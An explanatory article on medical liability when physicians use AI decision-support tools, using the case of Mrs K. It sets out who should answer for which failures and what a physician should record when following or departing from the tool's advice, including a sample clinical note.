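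Under the American Medical Association's 2019 policy on AI, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under the same policy, a person or organisation that requires physicians to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing its risks should bear the liability.

### Whether it is fair to blame the physician

Physicians can reasonably object to being held responsible for checks they can't make. They don't choose the training data, often can't find out whom the developers tested the tool on, and may have only seconds to respond to an alert. Suppliers know far more but sometimes use contracts to limit or exclude their responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026). A developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm its product causes also has less reason to spend money on making the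 product safer.

Phillips argues that someone on a hospital's procurement team should have a duty to assess and monitor its tools. She thinks negligence law can handle this because a court can divide the blame between a hospital that deployed a tool carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. However, nobody can predict how a court will divide the blame.

There are also good reasons to keep the physician answerable. She is the only person in this chain who meets Mrs K and can ask about a bleed that isn't in the record. If she could avoid all liability by following the tool, she would have less reason to ask. As Phillips points out, patients also don't choose the tool and may struggle to pursue a company that is abroad or insolvent. It helps them to have someone nearby who is answerable to them.

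These arguments are compatible if each party is answerable for the mistakes it could realistically have prevented.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked Mrs K about recent bleeding | The physician |
| The letter about her bleed never reached her record | The hospitals that sent and received it |
| The hospital bought a tool that nobody had tested on people over 80 | The hospital, and the developer if it concealed this |
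| An update changed the tool's calculations without warning | The developer |
| Physicians had ten seconds to review each alert | The hospital |

Several of these failures could happen together. The missing letter wouldn't excuse a physician who had plenty of time to ask Mrs K about her health. But it would be unfair to blame the physician for not discovering a faulty update that affected one patient in 200, because she might never see two such patients.

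The taskforce's standard allows for this, because under it reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. A physician who has 20 minutes with Mrs K should find out much more than one treating an unconscious patient in an emergency. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on courts to make allowances after someone has been hurt. If it needs physicians to check something, it should give them the time and information to do it. If it can't, it should add another safeguard or stop using the tool for that purpose, because requiring a physician to click "reviewed" on a recommendation she has no time to review doesn't make anyone safer.

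Fear of blame can also make a tool more dangerous by discouraging physicians from reporting its errors. Mansi and colleagues interviewed physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs. The physicians wanted to report errors, partly to protect other doctors' patients, but didn't know whether a ticked box or a comment would count as part of the medical record in a lawsuit. One said they would only give feedback copied from the medical notes. Another planned to email the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button. These reactions show that a hospital may collect few honest reasons for overrides unless it tells physicians how it will store and use them. The interviews don't show how the law would treat such feedback.

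### What to record

The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. In *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, Browne Jacobson, another law firm, expects courts to examine whether the physician entered the correct data and chose the right tool, and what the tool should have produced.

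This is a lot to write for every recommendation. Software can automatically save the version, the time, the inputs and the exact output, which is more reliable than a physician's summary. The physician then only has to write what the software can't record. Saving the exact output matters because a later version may answer the same question differently, making it hard to establish what the physician saw.

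| | If she follows the advice | If she departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Facts she confirmed herself | The fact or preference that changed the decision, and how she confirmed it |
| The evidence | Why the advice suits this patient | Why the tool's usual accuracy doesn't apply or doesn't settle the matter |
| Other opinions | Whom she consulted, if anyone, and what they advised | The same, especially if the decision is risky |
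| The conversation | The risks and alternatives she explained, and what the patient chose | The same, including the risk of not following the advice |
| What happens next | What would make her stop or change the treatment | When she will reconsider the advice |

Most physicians in the interview study already recorded advice from a specialist or pharmacist in difficult cases, and wanted to keep doing so when they used AI. Such a record can help show that a decision followed accepted practice, but only if the colleague knew the important facts. A specialist who heard "the AI recommends an anticoagulant" without hearing about the bleed would be endorsing the same mistake.

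Some physicians may prefer not to tell patients about the AI, like one interviewee who feared seeming no better than a computer. Not telling them would be risky, since the taskforce lists a lack of transparency among the possible grounds for negligence. Patients who found out later might also wonder what else the physician had left out.

Mrs K's physician could write:

> "The AI tool recommended starting an anticoagulant today. Its record lacked Mrs K's gastrointestinal bleed six weeks ago, which she described and the hospital confirmed by phone. I added the bleed and reran the tool, and the recommendation did not change. Mrs K fears a disabling stroke more than another bleed and wants treatment once it is reasonably safe. She understands that waiting carries a small risk of stroke. A specialist will advise this week on whether the source has healed, and we will decide on a start date at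 Friday's appointment. Mrs K knows the symptoms of a stroke and will call an ambulance if they occur."

The note takes a couple of minutes to write and would help the next physician even if nobody sued. It is also much better evidence than an account written after a stroke. By then the physician knows what happened and may remember her reasons as clearer than they were. She should record only the reasons that influenced her. A stock phrase such as "AI output reviewed and clinically correlated", pasted into every patient's record, would not show whether she had asked Mrs K about bleeding.
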